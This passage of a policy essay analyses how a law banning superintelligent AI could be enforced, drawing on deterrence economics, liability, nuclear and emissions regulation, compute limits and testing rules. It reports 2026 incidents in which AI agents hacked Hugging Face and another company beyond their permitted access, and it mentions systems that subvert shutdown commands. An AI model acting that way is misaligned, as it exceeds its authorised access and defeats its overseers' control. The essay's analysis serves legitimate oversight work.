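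The sponsors are worried about harms of very different sizes. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. After Chernobyl, the authorities evacuated the surrounding area, enclosed the reactor and modified others of the same design. They couldn't undo the harm, but people and institutions remained who could limit it and learn from it. A ban that relied on correcting violations afterward would have at least some value against an AI disaster of that kind.

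Correcting a violation afterward would not remedy the disempowerment or destruction of humanity, which the bill also names. A developer couldn't offset a permanent loss of human control with better performance the following year, and no one could collect the penalty.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty can still be useful if it persuades people not to commit the violation. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave economists their standard way to analyse this. In its simplest form, a penalty deters someone who cares only about the average financial result if

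p × F > G

where p is the probability of being caught and punished, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the violation.

For the power station, G is the $200,000 that the owner saves by not buying allowances and F is $5.2 million. The penalty deters the violation if p is above roughly 4%, even before counting the offset. With continuous monitors and automatic reconciliation, p is close to 100%, so a penalty well below the actual harm is still large enough to deter the violation.

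Suppose an AI developer expects a superintelligence to be worth $100 billion to it, and would lose its entire value of $500 billion if the government dissolved the company.

| Probability of punishment | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250 billion | Deterred |
| 20% | $100 billion | Break-even |
| 10% | $50 billion | Not deterred |
| 5% | $25 billion | Not deterred |

When detection is unlikely, the usual answer is to raise the penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $1 trillion to deter this company, which has only $500 billion to lose.

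The probability of punishment may also be lower than the probability of discovery. A developer that completed a superintelligence and kept control of it might become too powerful to punish. If it lost control, there might be no court left to punish anyone. The government would therefore have to catch most violators before they finished. In the example, if the government would discover 60% of violations but only a quarter of those discoveries would come early enough, the probability of punishment would be 15%. The expected penalty would then be $75 billion, and the company would go ahead.

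A developer who believed the system would kill everyone would already have the strongest possible reason to stop. The law has to influence developers who think the danger is small, or who expect a competitor to build the system if they don't. They will compare the reward with the legal penalty and give little weight to a catastrophe they don't expect.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when society should let people act and make them pay for any damage, and when it should impose safety rules in advance. One of his main arguments for rules in advance is that a firm may not be able to pay for all the harm it could cause.

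For example, a chemical firm with assets of $10 million might have a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a safety device that costs $300,000 and prevents the accident is worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than its $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000, and the device isn't worth the money to the firm.

Much richer companies have the same problem if the harm is large enough. An AI company with assets of $1 trillion and a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage could pay for only a hundredth of the harm, so it would expect to lose $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the expected damage to everyone was $1 trillion.

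Shavell's second argument for setting rules in advance is that the people responsible for harm sometimes avoid being sued, perhaps because nobody can prove who caused it or because the evidence has disappeared. The delays in 2026 suggest that this could happen with AI, and a company that expects to avoid being sued has even less reason to be careful.

Shavell also gave arguments for liability. Firms usually know more than regulators about the risks and benefits of their activities, and liability makes them use that knowledge. Liability is also cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to supervise everyone. Both points apply to AI, where developers plainly know more about their systems than any government does. Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and regulation together. But the case for relying on liability alone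 is very weak when no company could pay for the harm.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a way around this. Courts would add large punitive damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If an incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the punitive damages would be $10 billion, which a large AI company could afford. Companies would then have to take the catastrophic risk into account before any catastrophe happened.

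Weil's proposal could make companies take near misses much more seriously. But the court would need to know whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate it. The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If the first serious failure were the catastrophe itself, the company would never have paid anything.

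### Twenty years and the corporate death penalty

The American bill would punish violations with prison and dissolution rather than a charge per unit of harm. The prison terms of up to 20 years would apply only in some cases, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. MeriTalk describes the bill's "corporate death penalty" as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

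Prison partly solves the problem of firms that can't pay. A company can reimburse an executive for a fine but can't serve the executive's prison sentence, and a person with no money can still be imprisoned. Prison also punishes the people who decide whether to continue a training run. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A developer that was warned a system might cross the line, and trained it anyway, couldn't escape liability just by showing that it had hoped for a weaker system.

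The Atomic Energy Act, which the sponsors cite as a parallel, goes further and sets a minimum sentence of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority. But that offence is part of a system that also controls uranium and plutonium and licenses the people who handle them, so prosecution is not the main defence.

Dissolution is severe, but investors lose only what they invested, and employees can join another company. It could also hinder the clean-up, because the government would need the engineers who know where the copies are, money to pay them, and someone legally responsible for the computers. The statute should delay dissolution until the agency has finished destroying the copies, and should bar a liquidator from selling the weights, which might be the company's most valuable asset.

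Very heavy penalties can also make violations harder to discover. An engineer who reports that a model violates the ban might be reporting a crime she helped commit. The EPA has faced a milder version of this problem, and its audit policy reduces or waives part of the penalty for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A superintelligence ban needs a similar concession, at least for individuals who report early, because the government would probably depend on them to discover violations.

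### Incidents that people did correct

The 2026 incidents can support a much more optimistic view of correction. Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI traced it and stopped the agents, and outside investigators examined what happened. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. None of this required a new statute, and the companies presumably learned things that will make the next incident less likely.

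In their statement of 3 September, the sponsors quoted earlier promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and complained that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to keep them. That is too harsh, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced pauses. But those two companies decided for themselves what to pause and for how long, and they intended to resume.

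So correction can work for lesser failures, and a ban that ignored this would be worse. But these successes are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because they depended on limits that a superintelligence might not have. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done, the agents hadn't spread beyond the reach of the people trying to stop them, and the damage didn't threaten the institutions that had to respond. The record is also skewed, because it omits any incident that nobody has noticed.

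Defenders will have better AI too, which may let them notice and stop much more capable systems for a while. But a company that discovered a superintelligence in its own laboratory might have no other system capable of controlling it, and under a ban nobody else should have one either.

Early warning would make correction more useful if it left people enough time to notice the problem, report it, decide what to do and stop the system before they could no longer intervene. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, it grows by about 70% during an 84-day delay like the one in the Medicare case, which is uncomfortable but probably manageable. In the earlier example of runaway progress, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, only about 91 days remain after the third doubling, so the same delay would leave the government one week.

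A warning must also have legal consequences. If a statute prohibits a dangerous step short of superintelligence, the developer will usually still control the system when the government intervenes, and both the developer and the government will still exist to resolve the violation. However, such a law will sometimes stop systems that would never have become dangerous.

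## Limiting compute and warning capabilities instead

A ban can take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence if it limits something that developers reach earlier. The two main candidates are training compute and warning capabilities, such as the ability to automate AI research, and the American bill uses both. The limit has to be well below the level at which the drafter expects serious harm, to leave a safety margin. Nuclear regulators have long worked this way, because they can't wait for a meltdown to decide that a reactor is badly run.

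### How nuclear regulators use performance criteria

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes performance-based regulation as focusing on "desired, measurable outcomes" rather than prescribed procedures, with measures that ensure "an adequate safety margin". In a 1999 white paper, the NRC wrote that such a rule needs objective criteria against which a plant's performance can be measured or calculated, and must give the owner some freedom in how to meet them. It also wrote that failing a criterion, while undesirable, must not in itself create an immediate safety concern.

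The NRC can use performance rules in an industry whose worst accidents are intolerable because the condition about failure limits those rules to things that can go wrong without hurting anyone. Unplanned shutdowns, which came up at the 2002 workshop on performance standards, are one example. The NRC counts them per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, a little under a year, and gives each reactor a colour based on the count.

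| Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Colour | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green | Normal inspections |
| More than 3, up to 6 | White | An extra inspection |
| More than 6, up to 25 | Yellow | A broader extra inspection |
| More than 25 | Red | The most extensive inspection, and possibly orders to the owner |

The boundary at 3 reflects what is normal in the industry. NRC staff set the boundaries at 6 and 25 where they estimated that the additional shutdowns would raise the yearly chance of reactor core damage by about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, respectively.

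Suppose a reactor has four unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours. The reactor can normally keep running while inspectors look for the cause. A shutdown leads to an accident only if several other things also fail, such as the backup generators and the emergency pumps. Engineers have decades of records on how often each of those fails, so they can estimate how likely four shutdowns are to lead to a meltdown.

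An AI limit that follows this model requires an early measurement and a good reason to believe that a developer slightly over the limit is still far from catastrophe. Finding such a measurement is much easier than justifying that belief.

### Limits of 10^24 and 10^25 operations

A developer knows roughly how many operations its chips perform each second, so it can calculate a new model's training compute before training starts, and it can stop training at any point.

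The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could run its own checks on the other.

Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This cap complements the limits on training. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its peak speed at low precision, 16 chips would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A developer using a small hidden cluster to break the prohibition would have to avoid discovery the whole time.

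The House bill's pause would apply at 10^25 operations, ten times higher. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than that, and by June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had counted over 30 such models. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but there it triggers duties to assess and reduce risks rather than a ban.

None of those models has taken control of anything, which is some evidence that 10^25 operations are not enough to produce superintelligence with the methods developers have used so far. Scher and colleagues still chose a lower figure, partly because they expect better methods by the time any treaty takes effect. Their limit excludes models already in wide use, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

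The law also has to define a training run. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model, stops, and later uses another 6 × 10^24 to improve it. Each stage is under 10^25, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The limit should therefore apply to the total compute used to train a model, including the training of any earlier model it started from.

### How fast better methods erode the limit

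Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

operations after t years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10^25 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time on 16 H100s after 2 years |
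|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 days |

Today the same training would take those 16 chips almost 20 years. The last column doesn't account for the chips' limited memory, which could make a hidden run slower or impossible. Even so, at the highest rate, someone could reach the capability after two years with a run too small to require approval under the draft treaty.

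Lowering the compute limit from 10^25 to 10^24 offsets a tenfold improvement in efficiency. That improvement takes 25 months if efficiency triples each year, 15 months if it grows sixfold each year, and 7 months if it grows sixtyfold. The drafter has to choose among these rates to calculate how long a safety margin will last, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one.

The highest estimates may overstate the problem for a superintelligence ban, which mainly concerns capabilities nobody has reached yet. A developer trying to match an existing model can study its outputs and copy published methods, so the cost of catching up probably falls faster than the cost of reaching a new capability.

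Sanders and Casar's bill would adjust the compute limit every year to account for efficiency gains. If efficiency triples each year, a limit that was right in January is three times too lenient by December, and a reasonable safety margin could cover that. If efficiency improves sixtyfold, the department would need a safety margin of at least 60 for the limit to last until the next review. Each reduction would also make the limit apply to smaller companies and universities.

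A government can instead try to slow the erosion. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Governments could enforce them by tracking the researchers and interviewing them regularly. That may be feasible while few people can advance the most capable systems, but it is far more intrusive than metering chips. It also works much less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

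Some gains in capability don't involve training compute. A better harness can raise a model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, and developers can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer. Barnett suggests that governments may have to monitor the computing power used to run models if this makes them dangerous.

### What "precursor" means in Washington and London

Both bills restrict precursors, but the word means something different in each. In the British bill it refers to resources, much as in explosives law, where a precursor is a chemical someone could use to make a bomb. Chips and training compute are obvious candidates.

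The American bill applies the word "precursor" to capabilities. According to Reason, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. It bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them, including deployment within the company that built it.

The first characteristic on the list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason identifies hacking into computers as another. The sponsors' press release, as Orlando Advocate reprinted it, doesn't reproduce the list, but it mentions several capabilities that the sponsors want to stop:

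| Capability | What the press release says would happen |
|---|---|
| Developing biochemical weapons | The bill would "immediately halt" it, according to Casar |
| Developing new AI in place of humans | The same |
| Subverting shutdown commands | The new department would supervise its removal |
| Conducting unauthorised cyberattacks | The same |

A ban on possession is hard to reconcile with supervised removal, because engineers need to possess a system while they remove a capability from it, and so do the testers who check whether the removal worked. Without an exemption, a company that found a listed capability in its own model would be breaking the law while it fixed the problem. The bill should allow possession for a limited time after the company notifies the regulator.

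The phrase "could lead to" is also broad enough to cover abilities such as writing computer code or having a good memory. This does little harm if only the six listed characteristics count. If they are merely examples, prosecutors could argue for others, and the definition would be almost as uncertain as "superintelligence" itself. The statute should therefore say that a precursor characteristic "means" the listed items rather than "includes" them.

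Under the British approach, ministers could restrict a new kind of chip or training method if it became important, without waiting for a new Act. But developers would have less warning of what the rules would be.

### Whether Anthropic's models already qualify

Reason complains that the bill would outlaw today's AI. Its evidence is the sponsors' press release, which claims that AI models can do two things on the bill's list, "automate research to build smarter AI" and get around restrictions to hack into computers.

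The most detailed public evidence on automated research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes it at length. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 of its staff. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

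The bill doesn't appear to say how much acceleration counts as "greatly", and the answer could decide whether Anthropic's models are legal. The table compares three possible thresholds with three kinds of evidence. The staff figure comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Evidence | Estimate | Over 1.5 times? | Over 2 times? | Over 5 times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
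| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Probably | Unclear | No |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) | Probably | Unclear | Very unlikely |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The staff could be 12 times as productive at some of their work without the company progressing 12 times as fast. Experiments still take time to run, and some of the extra work may not be very valuable. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey partly for this reason, and it called the new self-reports hard to interpret.

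Part of the acceleration has other causes. METR attributed most of it to AI, though with significant uncertainty. If AI accounts for 60% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.5 times its earlier level. A statute that depends on whether an AI system accelerates research needs that lower figure, but nobody can measure it directly because there is no identical company without AI to compare against.

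Reason points out that the bill covers "automate" as well as "greatly accelerate", and "automate" avoids the dispute over what counts as "greatly". But it's still unclear how much of AI research a system must automate. If it must automate the whole process, Anthropic's models probably don't qualify yet, because METR was told that most of the gains came from AI assisting people. If automating any part is enough, the bill would cover almost any AI system that can write and run its own experiments.

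Casar, the bill's sponsor, seems to have the narrower meaning in mind. According to Common Dreams, he told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which the article describes as happening "without human input". Reason found that this term appears only once in the bill, without a definition. The bill's wording therefore seems to cover more than he described.

Reason's claim is strongest for hacking, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its claim about automated research is more convincing for Anthropic's internal models than for public products. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration are unreleased, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. A regulator who tested only public products would have missed them, so the sponsors were right to cover internal use.

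A regulator who watched only the size of training runs could have missed the acceleration too. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. A limit on compute still restricts what a developer can build, but it is a poor way to detect that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, which is a serious weakness. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was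 speeding up the research.

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration overall. Regulators who relied on such reports to enforce a precursor rule would have learned of the acceleration late.

### Why the sponsors want to act early

Sanders and Casar may not consider it a mistake if the bill covers current systems. Sanders compared AI development to a car racing towards a cliff, and said the driver should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. The press release says companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in a technology "that nobody can fully predict or control".

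The sponsors also rely on the incidents of 2026. Besides those involving OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes one at Meta, whose model hacked another company after a badly configured test gave it internet access. Some people who build AI agree with the sponsors. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

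These incidents show that companies sometimes lose control of their models for a while, but not how close those models are to superintelligence. The incidents are therefore better evidence for stricter safety rules than for any particular limit.

Barnett gives a more specific reason to act early. Training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Before training, a government can focus on a few very large data centres, but afterwards it may have to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy. This matters most for models that can do AI research, because just running them could produce better algorithms without another large training run.

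### Harmless systems stopped and dangerous ones missed

Any proxy will stop some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

| Proxy | A harmless system it might stop | A dangerous system it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A very large weather model | An unusually efficient model trained under the limit |
| AI research capability | A coding tool that speeds up human researchers but can't direct its own work | A model whose testers fail to draw the capability out |

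How many harmless systems a government should be willing to stop depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an AI system would bring society $10 billion in benefits if it is harmless and cause $100 trillion of damage if it is dangerous. Stopping it is worthwhile if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds roughly

$10 billion / $100 trillion = 1 in 10,000

So a government could reasonably stop thousands of harmless systems to prevent one catastrophe. The safe record of existing models doesn't rule out a risk of this size. If 30 similar models have caused no catastrophe, the next one could still have up to a 9.5% chance of causing one (at 95% confidence), which is almost a thousand times the break-even probability.

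But a drafter shouldn't rest the whole case on this calculation, because it can justify almost anything. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a one-in-a-billion risk could seem to outweigh the benefits of a valuable product. People who support a low limit still need a positive reason to think the systems above it might be dangerous. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is one such reason, and a much stronger one than the fact that a model used a lot of computing power.

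The calculation also assumes that the limit prevents the dangerous system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A purely American limit could therefore have most of the drawbacks while only delaying the danger. Sanders and Casar propose pursuing international agreements, but their pause wouldn't wait for one.

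A limit can also block safety work. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and the House bill's pause would stop them from doing so above the threshold. The law should exempt such changes once the regulator has reviewed them.

Supporters of a low limit reply that a government can always raise it later, while nobody may be able to reverse the creation of a superintelligence. This is a strong argument for caution, but it is less decisive than it sounds because some harms of delay are also irreversible. For example, if a low limit delays an AI-discovered treatment by two years, it will come too late for patients who die in that time.

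The drafter can trade one kind of mistake for the other by combining the proxies. Suppose a compute limit misses 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones, and a capability test misses 30% and wrongly stops 5%. If their mistakes are independent, the combinations perform as follows:

| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit only | 20% | 10% |
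| Capability test only | 30% | 5% |
| Stop a system that fails either | 6% | 14.5% |
| Stop a system only if it fails both | 44% | 0.5% |

The American bill broadly follows the "either" approach, since its compute pause and its list of precursors apply separately. That is the right choice for anyone who believes the danger could be permanent. The real benefit would probably be smaller than in the table, because the two rules' mistakes aren't fully independent. A developer trying to hide a dangerous project would have a motive to evade both.

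### A performance standard with less time to correct

A compute limit restricts an input, but a limit on warning capabilities is still a performance standard in form, because the developer can choose how to comply. For example, a company could keep its models from automating AI research by training them on narrower data or by building separate systems for separate jobs.

However, a warning capability is further from the harm than sulphur dioxide is, because it is in a sense an input to the next training run as well as an output of the last. The gas makes people ill, while a model that is good at AI research may injure nobody unless someone uses it to build something worse.

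Three conditions make emissions limits work, and one of them is continuous measurement. A limit on training compute largely meets that condition, provided the regulator knows where the chips are. A limit on warning capabilities meets it less well, because the tests still take weeks and their results still depend on the set-up. But these tests are easier to calibrate than tests for superintelligence, because AI systems that speed up research already exist and testers can compare teams that use them with teams that don't.

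Harm isn't proportional to how far a model exceeds a limit on compute or warning capabilities. A model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 operations isn't reliably 5% more dangerous than one trained with 10^25.

The safety margin is supposed to provide time to correct problems, and the NRC's condition is a good way to check whether it does. For each limit, a drafter can ask whether the government would still have time to act if a system crossed it tomorrow. For compute, it probably would at first, but this becomes less certain each year as training becomes more efficient.

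AI research is a harder case, because progress on this precursor shortens the time left after the warning. If a regulator sets a limit two years short of the danger at the current pace of research, and AI then doubles that pace, the margin shrinks to one year. If the pace doubles again, the margin shrinks to six months. The regulator should therefore calculate the margin from the fastest pace it considers plausible, and the law should require the developer to stop as soon as it crosses the limit, rather than at the next yearly review.

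## Tools of emissions law that a ban can use

Besides setting limits, emissions law specifies who needs permission to operate, who has to prove what, and what happens when a measuring instrument breaks. Some of these rules, like the limits themselves, depend on measurement being continuous, harm being proportional to the excess, and there being time to correct it. A ban on superintelligence can borrow several of the rules that don't depend on these conditions.

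### Permission before construction

Section 165 of the Clean Air Act requires a permit to build a large new source of pollution in an area with acceptable air. The applicant has to show that the plant will use the best available controls and won't raise pollution in the surrounding air above national standards. EPA also requires power stations in the Acid Rain Program to hold, and periodically renew, operating permits that set out how they will comply.

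A construction permit relies on predicted emissions, because the plant doesn't exist yet and there is nothing to measure. Suppose a planned 500-megawatt unit will burn 200 tons of coal an hour, and the coal is 1% sulphur. The coal burned each hour contains two tons of sulphur, which become four tons of sulphur dioxide because the added oxygen weighs as much as the sulphur. A scrubber that removes 95% leaves 400 pounds an hour, or 0.8 pounds per megawatt-hour. The agency can check this arithmetic before construction starts.

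An AI developer can predict a model's training compute in the same way, but not its capability. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the field has no strong basis for predicting how development inputs affect what a model can do. A permit should therefore authorise a set number of operations and require stops for testing along the way. For example, a developer might get permission for 8 × 10^24 operations, with outside tests after every 2 × 10^24.

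The American bill already contains much of this. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, they would need authorisation even to develop the models. Requiring it that early matters because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. The statute should also treat an unanswered application as a refusal, so that an overloaded department doesn't approve dangerous runs by default.

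Data centres need a separate permit, because building plans don't show what the chips will train. The regulator could use the permit to require meters, a register of chips and access for inspectors. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill would give the head of the new department complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure. In March, Sanders (2026) introduced a blunter bill in the U.S. Senate. It would pause construction of new data centres until Congress enacts AI safeguards, but a pause on construction doesn't control what existing data centres train.

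### When a monitor fails

If missing emissions data had no penalty, the owner of a dirty power station would have a reason to leave a broken monitor unrepaired. Part 75 of the federal rules, which governs emissions monitors, therefore requires the operator to fill gaps in the data with assumed emissions, which are generally set higher as the gaps become longer or more frequent.

Suppose a unit without a scrubber runs at full power for 30 hours while its sulphur dioxide monitor is not working. The exhaust flow is 70 million cubic feet an hour, and the readings just before and after the gap average 300 parts per million. The table applies the steps in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* to invented readings.

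| Share of operating hours with valid data | Value the operator must use | Parts per million | Tons reported for the 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 400 | 70 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of the same hours | 450 | 78 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the same hours | 600 | 105 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 900 | 157 |

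If the gas stayed at 300 parts per million, the unit emitted 52 tons. An owner in the bottom row would still report 157 tons and need 105 more allowances than the real emissions required. For a gap of 24 hours or less, an owner in the top row would report the average, 300 parts per million.

The share of valid data is normally calculated over the last 8,760 operating hours, so a unit falls below 80% only if more than 1,752 of those hours lack valid data. The harshest substitute value therefore mostly affects owners who have neglected their monitors for months. But it also applies to a new monitor that has not produced valid data, according to eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*. An owner can avoid substitution by using a certified backup monitor.

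A plant with a scrubber can qualify for less severe substitute values for a gap in its monitoring data by showing that the scrubber was working during the gap. J. J. Keller's *Units with add-on emission controls* describes one such option for units with 80% to 90% valid data, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires owners who use these options to keep the supporting records.

EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021) examined 181 million operating hours at 3,963 units from 2015 to 2019 and found that 99.4% of the data came from actual measurements. The values most likely to overstate emissions made up less than 0.3%. EPA says owners have an incentive to avoid missing data because it can lead them to over-report emissions. The figures don't show how much this incentive improved the record, since there is no comparison group of plants without it.

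The rule has a gap. If the owner switched to much dirtier coal during a 20-hour monitor outage, the unit could emit more than it had to report. More generally, a drafter should make the assumed value at least as bad as the worst plausible true value, because otherwise an owner can benefit from missing data.

Lawmakers can also choose the opposite presumption. An older sulphur dioxide rule for outdoor air, in the Code of Federal Regulations, filled missing hours with zeros, so an incomplete day counted as exceeding the standard only if it was over the limit even with those zeros included. This presumption favors the polluted area and would be a terrible choice for a superintelligence ban.

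### Treating an untested model as over the limit

A boiler can't emit more sulphur than its coal contains, so an engineer can calculate a maximum potential concentration. But Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on an AI model's capabilities. So when a test result is missing, the law has no safe number to substitute and should treat the model as over the limit.

A drafter could still make the assumption depend on what the regulator knows:

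| What the regulator has | What the law assumes |
|---|---|
| A recent independent test with full access to the model | The measured score plus a margin for error |
| A test of an earlier version | At least the best score of any model trained with similar compute |
| A test that the testers consider unreliable | Over the limit, unless other evidence is convincing |
| No test, or a refusal to give access | Over the limit |

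If the law assumes a model is over the limit, its developer would have to stop training it, secure the weights and run it only for testing. That assumption alone shouldn't be enough to send anyone to prison, because American prosecutors have to prove each element of a crime. But running a model without a valid test could be a separate offence, which would be much easier to prove than building a superintelligence.

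This would sometimes stop harmless systems. Suppose a university trains a protein model with 5 × 10^23 operations on 500 rented H100 chips, at $2 per chip per hour. Training takes about 12 days and costs $280,000. Keeping the chips idle for six weeks while the university waits for a test costs another $1 million. The university could return the chips and lose only time, but that may matter more than the money if a competitor is close to the same discovery. A small laboratory might give up, though a large company could easily absorb the delay.

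The rule would be a much heavier burden when testers can't assess a model. OpenAI would have had to withhold GPT-5.6 Sol because METR couldn't measure its time horizon reliably, even though other evidence suggested that the model was no great advance. The third row therefore needs an exception that lets developers submit other evidence, much as a power station can submit its scrubber records.

The regulator could also reduce the burden on harmless systems by certifying several testing organisations, so that developers don't all have to wait in one queue, and by exempting models that clearly can't do AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might allow no more than 5% computer code in a model's training data and require a low score on AI research benchmarks. A protein model could probably meet both requirements.

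Developers will sometimes miss a test through no fault of their own. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a temporary EPA rule let power stations delay some quality checks without switching to substitute data, if they completed the checks as soon as they safely could. The rule could last at most 180 days. An AI regulator with a shortage of testers could postpone a deadline or waive a fee. But unlike a power station with a late check, an untested model might be something new, so the regulator shouldn't let the training continue.

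Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a milder version in S. 2938, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to government testing before putting them on the market. As described, the bill wouldn't stop a company from using an untested model in its own laboratory.

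### Readings from the equipment

According to J. J. Keller, when the monitor at a scrubber's outlet fails, an operator with EPA's approval can estimate emissions from the inlet concentration and the scrubber's removal efficiency. If 800 parts per million enter and the scrubber is assumed to remove 95%, the estimate is 40. If it actually removes only 90%, 80 leave, so a small error in the efficiency makes the estimate half the true figure. EPA allows this method only if the outlet monitor has supplied valid data at least 90% of the time, so the estimates fill occasional gaps in direct measurement but don't replace it.

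Electricity use is an obvious surrogate for computation in a data centre. Training with 10^25 operations takes about 2.8 million chip-hours if each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is 3.9 gigawatt-hours. A site that used only one gigawatt-hour all year could not have completed the run on such chips. But a 100-megawatt site uses 3.9 gigawatt-hours in 39 hours, so an illegal run could easily go unnoticed among ordinary work in a monthly electricity bill.

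Better surrogates would show what the chips are doing. Scher describes software that classifies workloads by power draw, memory bandwidth use and customer, much as cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. It might distinguish training from inference (running an existing model), but it would have more trouble distinguishing forbidden from permitted research. These surrogates don't measure capability, and there is no direct capability monitor to check them against, so the law should use them only to enforce limits on compute and training.

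### Signatures, outside testers and defeat devices

Each power station in the Acid Rain Program has a designated representative, a named person who signs its submissions and can be punished for false statements. Signed statements make it harder for executives to claim that nobody was responsible. A ban can use them because they don't require continuous measurement or harm that rises in proportion to the quantity regulated, but the signatory must be able to find out whether the statement is true.

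Executives at an AI company could find it difficult to sign an accurate certificate. In the days before OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, an executive there could apparently have signed a false certificate in good faith. The certificate should therefore list what the signatory checked, such as the records of every agent with network access.

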